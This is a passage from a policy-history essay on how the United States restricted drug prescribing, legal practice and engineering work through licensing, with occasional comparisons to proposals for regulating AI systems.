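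Later in 1938 the FDA issued a regulation that required a manufacturer seeking the exemption to mark the drug for sale on prescription only, ship it solely for that purpose, and word any directions so that a layperson would not understand them. If a pharmacist then sold the drug without a prescription, the exemption lapsed, the drug counted as misbranded, and the pharmacist had broken federal law. A manufacturer could thus make a drug prescription-only by labeling it that way.

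Many manufacturers chose that label for drugs that people could safely have used on their own because, as Reilly explains, they made more money that way. In 1944 the FDA tried to stop this by allowing the prescription label only on drugs that experts did not generally recognize as safe and effective without a doctor's supervision. Every other drug had to carry full directions and be sold without a prescription.

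### Who wanted compulsory prescriptions

The economist Peter Temin and the historian Harry Marks disagree about who was responsible for the change. In *The Origin of Compulsory Drug Prescriptions* (1979) and later work that Reilly draws on, Temin argues that the FDA created compulsory prescriptions by itself. His evidence is mainly the law and the record of its passage: the Act contained no such requirement, its sponsors had promised to protect self-medication, and the regulation appeared within months. He thinks the regulation reflected a belief, typical of the New Deal, that the market did not protect consumers well enough and that ordinary people could not follow directions for some drugs, however carefully written.

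Temin also describes how patients lost some control over what they paid for drugs. Before 1938 most drug advertising appeared in the popular press, and a customer who disliked the price of one remedy could buy another. Afterward manufacturers increasingly advertised to doctors, who chose the drug but didn't pay for it and often didn't know what it cost, so demand responded less to price.

Marks (1995), in *Revisiting 'The origins of compulsory drug prescriptions'*, found in the FDA's administrative records that industry had proposed the prescription label and the FDA had agreed to it. People at the time understood and accepted the reasons for restricting certain drugs. On this account, the FDA spent the following decade trying to keep manufacturers from abusing the label.

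The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Temin's sources show that the regulation, not Congress, ended free choice for these drugs, and Marks's finding doesn't change that. The agency's files can show who asked for the rule, which the statute and the regulation can't, though officials kept those files and may have described their own motives favorably. The later history fits Marks better, because an agency bent on taking drugs away from patients would hardly have issued the 1944 rule, which forced manufacturers to put safe drugs on open sale.

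The FDA did want more power, though. In October 1948 its commissioner, Paul Dunbar, told the National Association of Retail Druggists that a filled prescription was like a canceled check, so pharmacists could not refill one without a new order, however safe the drug. Robert Fischelis, who led the American Pharmaceutical Association, accused the agency of a power grab. He pointed out that its court cases had almost all concerned amphetamines (stimulants) and barbiturates (sedatives), while its definition of a dangerous drug was much broader. George Larrick, a senior FDA official at the time and later its commissioner, answered the charge in Hopkins (1968), *An Interview With Mr. George P. Larrick*. He admitted that he was not impartial, but said the agency had anticipated many powerful new drugs that laypeople could not be expected to understand.

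### Congress writes the test

Pharmacists complained that two brands of the same drug could carry different labels, so that a druggist could legally sell one over the counter but not the other. Representative Carl Durham and Senator Hubert Humphrey, both pharmacists, sponsored a bill to fix this. Under their 1951 version, the head of the Federal Security Agency, which then included the FDA, would have to draw up a list of prescription drugs by name.

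Oscar Ewing, who headed that agency, was also President Truman's advocate for national health insurance. When a congressman asked how he would decide what went on the list, Ewing said it was "just a matter of someone's judgment." He conceded that an administrator might even restrict aspirin. A House committee tried to save the list by requiring him to follow the general opinion of scientific experts, but drug manufacturers replied that he could always find experts who agreed with him. Joseph O'Hara of Minnesota called the bill "the handmaiden of socialized medicine," and the House voted to remove the list.

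The Durham-Humphrey Amendment, which became law on October 26, 1951, set a general test for which drugs need a prescription. A drug needs one if it is safe to use only under the supervision of a licensed practitioner, whether because of its toxicity or other potential for harm, the method of its use, or the "collateral measures" that must accompany it. A drug that a nurse has to inject into a vein might need a prescription because of its method of use, and one that calls for regular blood tests because of the collateral measures. The law also required prescriptions for certain habit-forming drugs and for new drugs that the FDA had cleared for prescription use only. It forbade refills of prescription drugs without a doctor's authorization, which could be given by telephone.

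British chemists could see from a named list exactly which poisons to lock up, but a new poison stayed on open sale until someone added it. The American test covered new drugs at once, but each manufacturer applied it first, and the FDA had to sue if it disagreed. Proposals to restrict access to powerful AI models involve the same choice between a list and a test. Larrick, who had wanted a list, later decided that losing it had mattered little, because more and more drugs were new and the FDA could ask for a prescription label when it reviewed them.

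Under the amendment, federal law determines which drugs require a prescription, and state law largely determines who may prescribe them. This division matters again now that Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions.

### What the second person catches

Requiring both a prescriber and a pharmacist works best when they know different things. The doctor has examined the patient and can judge whether a headache is a sign of something more serious. The pharmacist can catch a misplaced decimal point in the dose, a forged signature, or a clash with another doctor's prescription if the patient fills both at the same pharmacy. Larrick thought the pharmacist's check had become more valuable as factories took over mixing medicines. The average doctor could no longer keep up with the dangers and doses of all the new drugs, so doctors telephoned good pharmacists to ask. He gave no figures for how many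 mistakes pharmacists caught.

The check is much weaker when a doctor is confident and wrong. Chloramphenicol, an antibiotic approved in 1949, caused fatal bone marrow failure in as many as one in 20,000 patients. FDA's *Drug Therapeutics & Regulation in the U.S.* recounts that the agency changed the label to warn prescribers, but they kept misusing the drug. The agency ordered its first boxed warning in 1961, but the misuse still took time to decline. A pharmacist who received such a prescription saw a real signature and a normal dose, and often had no way to know that the patient had only a minor infection.

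Amphetamines and barbiturates exposed a different weakness. A patient who wants a drug for its own sake has a reason to get around both professionals, and before 1951 this was easy. Larrick recalled that a customer could walk into almost any drugstore and buy practically anything except narcotics. He believed that most reputable pharmacists obeyed the new law, but much of the trade moved elsewhere, including to truck stops, where no licensed pharmacist could refuse a sale. According to FDA's *Part III*, these two kinds of drug took more of the agency's regulatory effort from the 1940s to the 1960s than all other drug problems combined, and some inspectors posed as truck drivers to catch sellers.

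Doctors also prescribed these drugs freely. The FDA approved nearly 30 applications for amphetamine and its chemical relatives in the decade after the patent expired. It did not require labels to limit their use against obesity to short periods and warn of addiction until the 1970s, after it had reviewed 200 trials with 10,000 patients. By 1968, Larrick had concluded that law alone could not solve the problem of nonmedical drug use.

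This check later failed with prescription opioids. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* notes that an overdose crisis followed even though governments heavily regulate how companies distribute, package and market them. In the United States, many of the pills reached patients on valid prescriptions. In 2007 a company affiliated with Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to a federal charge over marketing that had played down the drug's risk of addiction. When a manufacturer misinforms both doctors and pharmacists, a second professional's approval adds little protection. It can even make the drug look safer than it is.

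### Moving a drug between classes

A drug's class depends on what people know about it and how they use it, so regulators need a way to reclassify drugs. Britain's 1908 Act let the authorities move a poison from one part of the schedule to the other without new legislation. Other changes happened automatically. When the official British recipe for laudanum went from 0.75 to 1 percent morphine, it crossed a threshold, and chemists could then sell it only to people they knew, as *The Pharmaceutical Society and the Sale of Laudanum* (1916) explains. In 1921 new rules put heroin under the same restriction and extended it to opium preparations with as little as 0.2 percent morphine, according to *Alterations in the Poison Schedule under the Poisons and Pharmacy Act* (1921).

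American drugs more often move the other way, from prescription to over-the-counter sale. Most new drugs start as prescription drugs, and after some years the manufacturer may ask the FDA to allow the switch. Ibuprofen switched in 1984, at a lower dose than doctors usually prescribed. Delaying a switch can harm patients if the drugs already sold over the counter are worse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes compulsory prescriptions altogether, argues that the FDA steered allergy sufferers for years toward older antihistamines that made them drowsy, by requiring a prescription for the safer ones.

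Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, had a harder time winning approval for open sale. The FDA approved it for prescription use in 1999. It works best soon after sex and has to be taken within 72 hours, so waiting for a doctor's appointment can make it less likely to work. The manufacturer applied for open sale in 2003. The FDA refused the next year and raised concerns, including that easier access might make teenagers more promiscuous and less likely to use condoms.

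Reilly argues that Congress meant the 1951 test to cover medical harm to the person taking the drug, not effects on social behavior. Congress widened the FDA's role in 1962 by requiring its approval for all new nonprescription drugs and having it weigh their benefits against their risks. Even so, in Reilly's view, the agency could consider only social harms that were reasonably probable, and those predicted from emergency contraception were not. The FDA let adults buy the pills without a prescription in 2006, but pharmacists had to keep them behind the counter and check buyers' ages. In 2013, after a federal judge ordered it to lift the age limit, the agency approved a one-pill version for sale on open shelves to buyers of any age.

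## Law: a reserved act that nobody could define, 1898 to 2014

Early American bans on unlicensed legal work covered little beyond the courtroom. New York's 1898 law, for example, applied to people who appeared in court for others without a license or falsely claimed to be lawyers. Both offenses were easy to recognize, because a judge could see who was speaking for the defendant and check the roll of attorneys. Outside the courts, notaries, bankers and real estate agents drew up deeds and wills and told customers what the law required. Over the next forty years, lawyers' associations and judges extended the ban to much of this work, but they never agreed on how to define legal work.

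### From the courtroom to the office

Much of the competition that worried lawyers came from title companies, which were taking over real estate work, and trust companies, which were settling estates, according to *Lobbying and Litigating Against "Legal Bootleggers"* (Rigertas, 2009). The Chicago Bar Association set up a committee on unlicensed practice in 1905, and the New York County Lawyers' Association followed in 1914. *The Birth of the Movement to Prohibit the Unauthorized Practice of Law* (Rigertas, 2018) traces the later national campaign to bar associations in Illinois and New York.

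Judges also began to read the bans more broadly. In *People v. Alfani* (1919), New York's highest court upheld the conviction of a man who had drawn up a bill of sale and a mortgage for customers, though none of this work took place in court. The court thought that bad legal work was more dangerous in an office than in a courtroom, where a judge might notice it.

The same year, delegates from bar associations around the country met in Boston to discuss trust companies. According to Rigertas, William Piatt of Missouri complained that the companies won customers by promising to be quicker and more honest with money, which implied that lawyers were slow and dishonest. He did not argue that the companies did legal work badly. A committee then wrote a definition of law practice for the state legislatures to enact. Under it, anyone who did court work, gave legal advice or drafted legal documents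 as a vocation was practicing law.

Few legislatures enacted it. Colorado's bar had already lost a similar bill by a vote or two after trust companies lobbied against it, and California's bar failed four times between 1913 and 1921. Lawyers were the largest group in every legislature, but most did not belong to a bar association, and many apparently did not share the bar's views.

### The suits against the auto clubs

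The campaign revived during the Depression. The number of American lawyers had grown from 122,500 to 160,600 in the 1920s. Their incomes then fell by about 40 percent between 1929 and 1932, though doctors and engineers lost nearly as much. In 1930 the American Bar Association (ABA) appointed a committee on unauthorized practice. Sanders (1938), in the *Foreword* to a journal issue on the controversy, calls this committee the main force directing what followed. By 1938 more than 400 bar associations had committees of their own. A 1937 collection of court decisions on unauthorized practice devoted 98 pages to cases before 1930 and more than 700 to those since.

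The committees went after accountants, banks, collection agencies, notaries and undertakers. Their largest and most prominent targets were automobile clubs, according to *Auto Clubs and the Lost Origins of the Access-to-Justice Crisis* (Engstrom and Stone, 2024). Many clubs gave members a lawyer along with maps and towing. The lawyers defended members against traffic charges, sometimes including manslaughter, and pursued other drivers for the cost of repairs. They also fought speed traps, in which police and local magistrates arrested motorists on petty charges and shared the fines. In 1929 the roughly 1,100 clubs affiliated with the American Automobile Association handled 30,069 civil claims.

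The Chicago Motor Club had 65,000 members and about ten full-time lawyers. In 1931 they handled 8,640 property damage claims, worth $12.39 on average. The Chicago Bar Association's ethics code had expressly allowed such services since 1928, but in 1931 the association removed that exception and sued the club.

The club described its work at length to a court-appointed commissioner, and the bar association introduced no evidence. The commissioner found that the club had given its members valuable help and that its lawyers had used their own professional judgment, but he still concluded that the club was practicing law. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the club in 1935. Bar associations won similar cases in Ohio, Rhode Island, North Carolina and elsewhere. Within about ten years they had closed the clubs' legal departments.

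Engstrom and Stone argue that lawyers mainly wanted to protect their incomes, and some of the lawyers involved more or less admitted it. Jack Dworken, who brought several of the Ohio suits, said he was acting to help new lawyers who needed work. An Illinois bar leader said the campaign was meant both to protect the public and to improve the situation of lawyers. Few lawyers could have made a living from $12 claims, but Engstrom and Stone suspect that the Chicago club and others also took on better-paid injury cases, which the clubs denied.

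They also emphasize that the bar never produced a single club member harmed by the clubs' work. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the work was good. The bar's legal theory made the quality of the work irrelevant, so the bar had little need to look for victims, and nobody seems to have checked a sample of settled claims. One survey published in 1938 found that people were more satisfied with help from nonlawyers and organizations, including the automobile association, than from lawyers, but satisfied clients may still have settled for too little.

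### Lawyers who could not work for a company

Most clubs used licensed lawyers, so the usual objection to unlicensed practice did not apply. Bar associations argued instead that a corporation could not qualify for a law license and therefore could not practice law through employees who had one. The argument that a company is not a person kept companies out of law in the United States, although it had opened pharmacy to them in Britain in 1880.

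The bar's stronger argument was about loyalty. A lawyer on a club's payroll might settle a member's claim cheaply to save the club money, or avoid suing a business the club wanted to please. In 1928 the ABA had adopted an ethics rule, Canon 35, against letting a lawyer's services be "controlled or exploited by any lay agency" that came between lawyer and client. The Chicago club answered that it never told its lawyers how to handle a case, and that a fixed salary removed the temptation to drag out a case for hourly fees or to win at any cost for a share of the damages.

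Lawyers accepted similar conflicts elsewhere. Insurance companies could employ lawyers to defend their policyholders, even though the company usually paid the damages and so had an interest in the outcome. Canon 35 made an exception for charities that helped the poor. Engstrom and Stone point out that the bar never explained why divided loyalty was tolerable in these cases but not in an auto club.

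The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the ban in four cases between 1963 and 1971. One concerned an Illinois miners' union, which had employed a salaried lawyer for about half a century to help injured members claim workers' compensation. In six years its legal department had processed almost 2,000 claims and collected more than $2 million, all of which went to the workers or their families. The Illinois bar could not name one client the arrangement had harmed. In 1967 the Court held that the First Amendment protected the union's right to hire a lawyer for its members.

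The ABA's model rule bars lawyers from practicing in for-profit companies with nonlawyer owners. Most states follow the rule in some form, though Arizona and Utah have relaxed it. Nonprofit auto clubs could probably reopen their legal departments, but Engstrom and Stone found none that had. Where the ban remains, a for-profit company could not make an AI legal adviser lawful just by hiring a lawyer to approve its answers, because the company may not sell a lawyer's advice.

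### Courts take over the definition

Bar associations went to court partly because they kept losing in legislatures. Even when a legislature restricted unlicensed practice, it often exempted title companies, banks or auto clubs. In 1931 the ABA's committee abandoned the bar's earlier policy and announced that judges, not statutes, should define the practice of law. Bar associations were soon arguing that legislatures had no constitutional power to define it.

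They relied on the inherent-powers doctrine, which holds that courts have certain powers because they need them to work as an independent branch of government. No state constitution expressly gave courts the power to define law practice. The leading precedent, *In re Day* (1899), concerned only the admission of new lawyers. The Illinois Supreme Court had lengthened the study required of them from two years to three, and students already halfway through two-year courses protested. The legislature, with one dissenting vote, ordered the court to admit them. The court refused, saying that choosing its own lawyers was a judicial function.

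Judges extended this reasoning in the 1930s. They argued that if a court decides who may practice law, it must be able to punish people who practice without permission, which requires deciding what counts as practice. If a legislature could declare some activity not to be law practice, it could undo the court's decision. The judges concluded that only courts may define the practice of law.

A Louisiana case of 1936, *Meunier v. Bernich*, shows what this meant. A railroad had killed a child, and the parents hired a claims adjuster who was not a lawyer. The railroad offered $150. The parents refused it and hired a lawyer, who got them $4,000. When the adjuster sued for his 25 percent fee, he pointed out that a state statute expressly exempted his kind of work from the definition of law practice. The parents admitted that it did, and the local bar joined the case to support them. The appeals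 court held that the legislature had no power to create the exemption.

Massachusetts's highest court went further in 1935, saying that legislators could forbid corporations to practice law but could not permit them to. Two years later, Chief Justice Ellison of Missouri objected to similar reasoning in a partial dissent. He asked what would happen if courts were lax in regulating lawyers and the legislature could do nothing to protect the public.

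Rigertas doubts that the separation of powers requires courts to control who may do legal work. A court needs competent lawyers to appear before it, but its independence hardly depends on who fills in a lease. Judges also aren't neutral in these disputes, since they belong to the same profession as the lawyers who sue. When doctors oppose nurse practitioners, both sides can lobby the legislature, and most states now let nurse practitioners treat patients without a doctor's supervision. People who want a similar role in law usually have to persuade a court. California is an exception because its courts have let the legislature authorize some legal work by nonlawyers.

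### An accountant, a broker and a typist

The courts that claimed the power to define law practice have mostly avoided using it. According to Rhode and Ricca's *Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (2014), some states ban the unlicensed practice of law without defining it. Others define it circularly, as what lawyers do. Ohio's Supreme Court listed some typical legal tasks and then added "all action taken for [clients] in matters connected with the law."

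Missouri's statute is more precise. It defines the "practice of the law" as representing others before courts and similar bodies, or preparing papers for their proceedings. It also restricts "law business," which includes advising anyone "as to any secular law" or helping to draw up any document that affects legal rights, if done "for a valuable consideration."

Suppose an accountant tells a client that she may deduct part of her rent from her taxable income. This is paid advice about a secular law, so the Missouri definition covers it. Ohio's definition covers it too, and so does the circular test, because tax lawyers give the same advice every day. Read literally, all three make it illegal to do ordinary accounting without a law license.

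A real estate broker who fills in the names and price on a standard sales contract helps draft a document that affects legal rights. Courts have often allowed this. Washington's Supreme Court let licensed brokers complete standard forms after considering the cost and convenience to customers. Michigan's Supreme Court held in 2003 that nobody needs a law license to draft ordinary leases, mortgages and deeds. In 2011 Massachusetts's highest court decided that preparing a deed was law practice but that preparing a settlement form was not. A company that closes house sales in several states therefore has to learn what each one counts as law practice.

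Marilyn Brumbaugh ran a secretarial service in Florida and prepared papers for people who wanted a divorce without a lawyer. She never claimed to be a lawyer herself. In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), the state's Supreme Court allowed her to sell forms and type what customers had written on them. But she could not tell customers which form they needed or where to file it, and she could not correct their mistakes, even if they had put the wedding date where the date of separation belonged. A rule meant to protect people from bad legal help also kept her from fixing simple errors.

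Sanders had already explained in 1938 that a law reserving whatever lawyers do makes offenders of a great many people. A narrower law that reserves only what lawyers alone do covers hardly anything, because other people share nearly every kind of legal work. Missouri counts work as "law business" only if it is paid, which helps a little by exempting a neighbor who explains a lease for free, but free advice can be just as wrong.

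Under an act-based rule, a regulator should only have to ask whether someone performed the forbidden act. With law practice, the dispute is usually over whether what the person did counts as that act, and the accused learns the answer afterward. Enforcers may not mind this uncertainty. The staff attorney for Arkansas's unauthorized practice committee told Rhode and Ricca that the lack of a definition gave the committee "leeway."

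### Who complained, and who was hurt

In the summer of 2013, Rhode and Ricca surveyed the officials who enforce these bans. They got answers from 47 enforcement bodies, covering 42 states and the District of Columbia, and reviewed 103 court cases from the previous ten years. Rhode was a longtime critic of the bans. As a law student in the 1970s, she had worked in a legal aid office that gave up its do-it-yourself divorce kit when local bar officials threatened to file charges.

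Of the 31 bodies that gave figures on who made complaints, 23 said that customers made half or fewer, and 13 said that lawyers made at least half. Most officials thought unauthorized practice threatened the public (84 percent) and lawyers (78 percent). Yet 69 percent could not recall a case of serious injury in the past year. Nearly all who could recall one described fraud against immigrants.

Judges seldom considered harm either. In a quarter of the 103 cases, they asked whether the conduct had hurt or could hurt anyone, and in 11 percent, whether it met a public need. In more than half of the cases, the issue came up in some other lawsuit rather than an enforcement action, for instance when a company's president tried to represent it in court. Only 3 percent of the cases concerned immigration, where officials saw the most harm.

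The 69 percent figure is a weak measure of injury because it is based on what officials remembered rather than a count of people hurt. Someone whose will is badly drafted never learns of the mistake, and undocumented immigrants have good reason not to go to the authorities. Some bodies kept no statistics and gave estimates, and some left questions unanswered. The court cases are unrepresentative because most disputes end with a warning letter or another informal settlement. Rhode and Ricca also added leading cases from four large states because their first search seemed incomplete.

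The survey also cannot show what would happen without the ban, which may be preventing injuries. There was no comparison like the one between states that licensed midwives and states that had not yet done so. Still, these officials had good reason to remember serious injuries, since such cases would justify their work. Virginia's ethics counsel conceded that the bar had been unable to prove any harm from nonlawyers who prepare routine documents.

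### The case for the ban

Immigration fraud is the bar's strongest example. In some Latin American countries a *notario público* is a trained legal professional, but in the United States almost anyone can become a notary public. Some notaries exploit the confusion by taking large sums from immigrants and then doing nothing, or filing papers that should never have been filed. Taking money for work with no intention of doing it is already fraud, but a prosecutor must prove intent and usually needs the victim to testify. A ban on unlicensed practice lets the state act on an advertisement or a filed form before anyone has lost a case.

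Prevention matters more in law than in many other trades because some legal mistakes are permanent. A person who misses a filing deadline may lose a valid claim forever, and a signed settlement usually cannot be reopened. If the parents in *Meunier* had accepted the railroad's $150, they would probably have given up the other $3,850. William Robinson, then president of the ABA, argued in a 2011 letter to the New York Times that even an uncontested divorce could have serious long-term consequences for a person's family and finances. But most people in family court already face these risks without a lawyer, and the ban does not provide them with one, so their choice is often between a nonlawyer's help and no help at all.

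Rhode and Ricca cite evidence that nonlawyers can do such work well. In a British study of low-income clients with problems such as housing and welfare benefits, nonlawyers generally got better results than lawyers. The researchers concluded that specialization predicted quality better than professional status did. This supports letting trained specialists do the work more than it supports letting anyone do it, and Rhode and Ricca themselves want to license nonlawyers rather than abolish licensing.

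Lawyers also owe their clients duties that other advisers may not owe. A lawyer can lose their license for representing both sides of a dispute or passing a client's secrets to the opponent. Courts generally cannot force a lawyer to reveal what a client said when asking for legal advice. Someone who confides in an unlicensed adviser usually lacks that protection, and may not find out until the other side demands the conversation as evidence. A narrower license for nonlawyers could impose the same duties of loyalty and secrecy, but in most states the courts would decide whether to create one.

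## Engineering: one signature that answers for the work of many, 1907 to the present

Engineering laws make one licensed person answer for a design and let people without a license do much of the work. A team that designs a bridge may include recent graduates, drafters and specialists who have never taken a licensing exam. A licensed professional engineer, or PE, directs their work, a role the profession calls "responsible charge." When the plans are finished, the PE stamps them with a personal seal and becomes responsible for all of them, including the parts other people drew.

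Under Missouri's 1978 statutes, as Judge Smith explains in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), an employee without a license could do engineering work if a licensed engineer directed, supervised and checked it. An engineer who sealed any plan for a project took responsibility for the whole project, unless they attached a signed statement disclaiming particular documents. Engineers committed a misdemeanor if they sealed plans that neither they nor people under their immediate personal supervision had prepared. Missouri thus forbade engineers to do roughly what Utah's AI renewal program allows clinicians to do, which is to be the named prescriber without ever dealing with the patient.

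Missouri defined engineering as work that requires engineering education, training and experience, which is nearly as circular as the definitions of law practice. The vagueness matters less in construction because a public official usually sees the plans. According to *The Professional Engineering Century* (McGuirt 2007), only a licensed engineer may take responsible charge of a project, work as a consultant, or file plans that a public authority has to approve. An official can reject plans that lack an engineer's seal, much as a pharmacist can refuse to dispense without a prescription.

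In 2007, candidates for a license had to pass an eight-hour exam on fundamentals, work for four years, and pass a second eight-hour exam in their own branch. Most engineers never do this. According to *Professional Regulation*, by the National Society of Professional Engineers, about 28 percent of 1.8 million American engineers are licensed. The share varies widely by branch. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) reports that 31 percent of civil engineers held a license in 2012, but only 9 percent of electrical engineers did.

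### Water maps, a dam and a school

Wyoming passed the first of these laws in 1907 to address mistakes in irrigation maps. Anyone who wanted to irrigate land with the state's water had to file an application with a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs involved. Clarence Johnston, who became state engineer in 1903, found that lawyers, notaries and other untrained people were drawing many of the maps, and their mistakes made it hard for his staff to supervise the water supply. He and several colleagues wrote the bill, which required people who presented themselves to the public as engineers or surveyors to register with a board of examiners. The board tested applicants, and *License Applications, 1907-1917*, in the state archive's WyoComet, records their experience and scores.

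Johnston later wrote to a friend that "a most astonishing change took place within a few months" in the quality of the maps. He was praising his own law, but as the official who received the maps, he could compare those from before and after it.

Disasters played a larger part in the profession's account of later laws. McGuirt, writing in NSPE's magazine, presents California and Texas as acting only after engineering failures. Both states did pass their laws after a disaster, but the disaster only partly explains why.

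The St. Francis Dam north of Los Angeles failed in 1928 and killed more than 500 people. The next year, California created a licensing board for civil engineers to address the broad worry that anyone could practice as one. The failure had also exposed a more specific gap in the law, which Cougar News describes. California exempted cities from the rule that outsiders must review a dam's design, and Los Angeles had built this one. According to SCVHistory, a local history site, engineers and others came to agree that the state had to regulate the construction of every dam, whether a city or a private company owned it. The legislature passed a law to that effect in August 1929. The disaster probably helped both laws to pass.

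The Texas Society of Professional Engineers, founded in 1936, began pushing for a licensing bill in the next legislature. On March 18, 1937, a gas leak blew up a school in New London, Texas, and killed nearly 300 students and teachers. Many people thought poor engineering was partly to blame and pressed for a law, according to SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*. The governor signed the licensing act ten weeks after the explosion, and Lessons of the 1937 Texas School Explosion's *The Texas Engineering License* (2013) reproduces the state board's statement that legislators passed it as an emergency measure. The explosion seems to have sped the passage of a bill that engineers already wanted. More than half the states had passed similar laws by 1932. Texas also began requiring a warning smell in natural gas, which is naturally odorless, and that rule protected people whether or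 not an engineer had made a mistake.

Engineers also wanted licensing for their own benefit. David Steinman, the bridge builder who founded NSPE, said in 1932 that licensing laws protected the public but were also necessary for the profession's "good name." When California legislators proposed to regulate other branches of engineering in the 1940s, the state's civil engineers feared that a court might strike down the new law and that they would then lose their existing benefits, according to Engineering and Science (1947). They got the legislature to keep their 1929 act and amend it instead. In 1947, Montana became the last state to pass an engineering licensing law.

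### The industrial exemption

Hur and colleagues describe a bargain in which professional associations pushed for licensing, and manufacturers accepted it on condition that they could keep using unlicensed people for most tasks. That condition became the industrial exemption. Missouri's version covered a manufacturer's full-time employees when their engineering work related to making, selling or installing its products. The details differ between states, but a writer for Design World knew of no state without some form of the exemption.

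An engineer who designs brakes for a carmaker therefore usually needs no license, while one who designs a highway bridge does. Other safeguards apply to manufactured products. Carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal government must approve an airliner's design before airlines can fly it. Independent laboratories test electrical appliances against published standards. People injured by a defective product can sue the manufacturer, often without having to prove carelessness.

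This division makes some sense, because the law has more reason to rely on the designer when testing the finished work is impractical. A carmaker can crash several copies of a new model before selling any, but nobody can load a finished bridge until it breaks and then open it to traffic. An AI model is closer to the car, because its developer can test one copy and learn something about all of them, although a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a car.

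Licensed engineers have long attacked the exemption. Machine Design's *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* states the complaint in its title. NSPE points to the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010 after work that the exemption allowed to be done without licensed engineers. It also cites the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 after non-engineers overruled engineers. Neither case shows that a license would have changed the outcome, and NSPE's members would get more work if the exemption ended. But Challenger suggests how licensing might help, because managers would find it harder to overrule an engineer whose signature the law required.

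The exemption also limits how much licensing can raise engineers' pay, because employers can hire unlicensed engineers instead. As one would expect, Hur and colleagues found that licensing had only small effects on the labor market between 2001 and 2012.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City opened about 1980 with three walkways across its lobby. Two hung one above the other, at the second and fourth floors. In the original design, six long steel rods ran down from the roof through both walkways, and each walkway rested on its own set of nuts on the rods.

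Havens Steel Company, which made the steelwork, found this difficult to build and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one connecting the roof to the upper walkway and the other connecting the upper walkway to the lower one. This seemingly minor change doubled the load on the joints between the rods and the upper walkway. It was as if two people had been holding the same rope, and the lower one let go and clung to the other's legs. The rope would bear the same weight, but the upper person's grip would have to support both people.

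On July 17, 1981, two walkways at the Kansas City Hyatt Regency fell into a crowded lobby. The Missouri court counted 114 dead and at least 186 injured, while investigators from the National Bureau of Standards counted 113 dead. Their report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982), found that the joints as built had about 31 percent of the strength that the city's building code required. The joints in the original design would have had about 60 percent, which also violated the code, but they could have held the 63 people who, by the investigators' count, were on the walkways.

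Daniel Duncan, a licensed engineer, ran the structural work at the firm G.C.E. He approved the switch from one rod to two and assured an architect that it was safe, without doing the calculations to check. When a technician at his firm asked about the switch, Duncan answered that it was "basically the same." Duncan and Jack Gillum, the firm's president, then approved the detailed drawings that Havens had prepared, which the contractor and the architect had also stamped.

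With so many people involved, each could assume that someone else had done the difficult part. Duncan testified that he expected Havens to design the joints. Havens thought Duncan had already designed them, because his drawings looked finished. The engineers had one more chance to find the mistake when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid G.C.E. to check all the steel in the lobby. They reported that they had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory, but they had checked only the roof.

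Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, argued that he could not answer for later drawings by another company's employees because he had no authority over those employees. Judge Smith rejected this because Gillum had sealed the plans without a disclaimer, which made him responsible under the statute for the whole engineering project. The industry's custom of leaving some joints to the steel company did not help the engineers either. As a manufacturer's staff, Havens's employees were exempt from licensing, so no licensed person would have answered for their work if the seal had not covered it.

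A state commission held 27 days of hearings and found both men guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty." The board revoked their licenses and the firm's certificate. The appeals court upheld the revocations in 1988 but threw out one finding against Gillum because the board had never charged him with it.

Smith also held that the engineers could have lost their licenses even if the walkways had stayed up, because they had already failed in their duty when the defective design went into the building. In principle, then, a board can act before anyone gets hurt, but here it filed its complaint more than two years after the collapse. Both men had passed the entry tests, so those had not helped either. Responsible charge did settle who had to answer, which might otherwise have been hard to decide among an engineering firm, a steel company,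 an architect and a contractor.

### Who may say "engineer"

An engineering board's power depends partly on how broadly it interprets the word "engineer." Mats Järlström has a Swedish degree in electrical engineering but no American license. In 2013 a traffic camera in Oregon caught his wife at a red light. He spent three years studying how traffic engineers set the length of a yellow light, and concluded that their formula didn't account for drivers who slow down to turn.

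When Järlström wrote to Oregon's engineering board for help, it replied that he had broken the law by calling himself an engineer. He kept presenting his ideas, including to the television program *60 Minutes*. In 2016 the board fined him $500 for using the title and for publicly criticizing the formula, which it treated as practicing engineering without a license.

Järlström sued, and the board returned the fine and admitted that it had violated his right to free speech. In *Järlström v. Aldridge*, Magistrate Judge Beckerman (2018) then struck the word "engineer," used on its own, from the law's list of protected titles. Unlike "M.D.," the word has no fixed meaning, and earlier judges had noted jobs such as custodial engineer and ferry engineer. The board had also pursued people who used the word while running for office or opposing a ballot measure. Oregon still reserves the title "professional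 engineer" for people with a license.

Beckerman left the ban on unlicensed practice in place. Järlström had pointed to two other people whom the board had pursued for criticizing public projects, but clients had asked them for professional analysis, which she thought the state could regulate. Under her order, Järlström may publish and discuss his theories freely, but he may not work on traffic light timing for an agency that controls it unless a licensed engineer reviews the work and accepts responsibility for it. An act-based rule for AI that drew the same line between giving an opinion and carrying it out would face fewer free speech objections.

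### The exam that few software engineers took

In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, opposed the idea the following year. Its leaders thought software engineering was too immature to license. Nobody could yet name a body of knowledge that reliably produced safe programs, so a license would falsely assure the public that its holders could reliably write them. State legislators had faced much the same problem with doctors in the 1840s. In 2000 the ACM also withdrew from a joint project with another professional society, the IEEE Computer Society, because it had become too closely tied to licensing.

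Supporters carried on without it. Texas at first licensed some software engineers on experience alone, but it stopped in 2006, and candidates then had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), NSPE, two bodies from the electrical engineers' institute IEEE, and the Texas board developed a software exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) first offered it in 2013.

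In its first five sittings, 81 people took the NCEES licensing exam in software engineering. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture. NCEES dropped the exam after April 2019.

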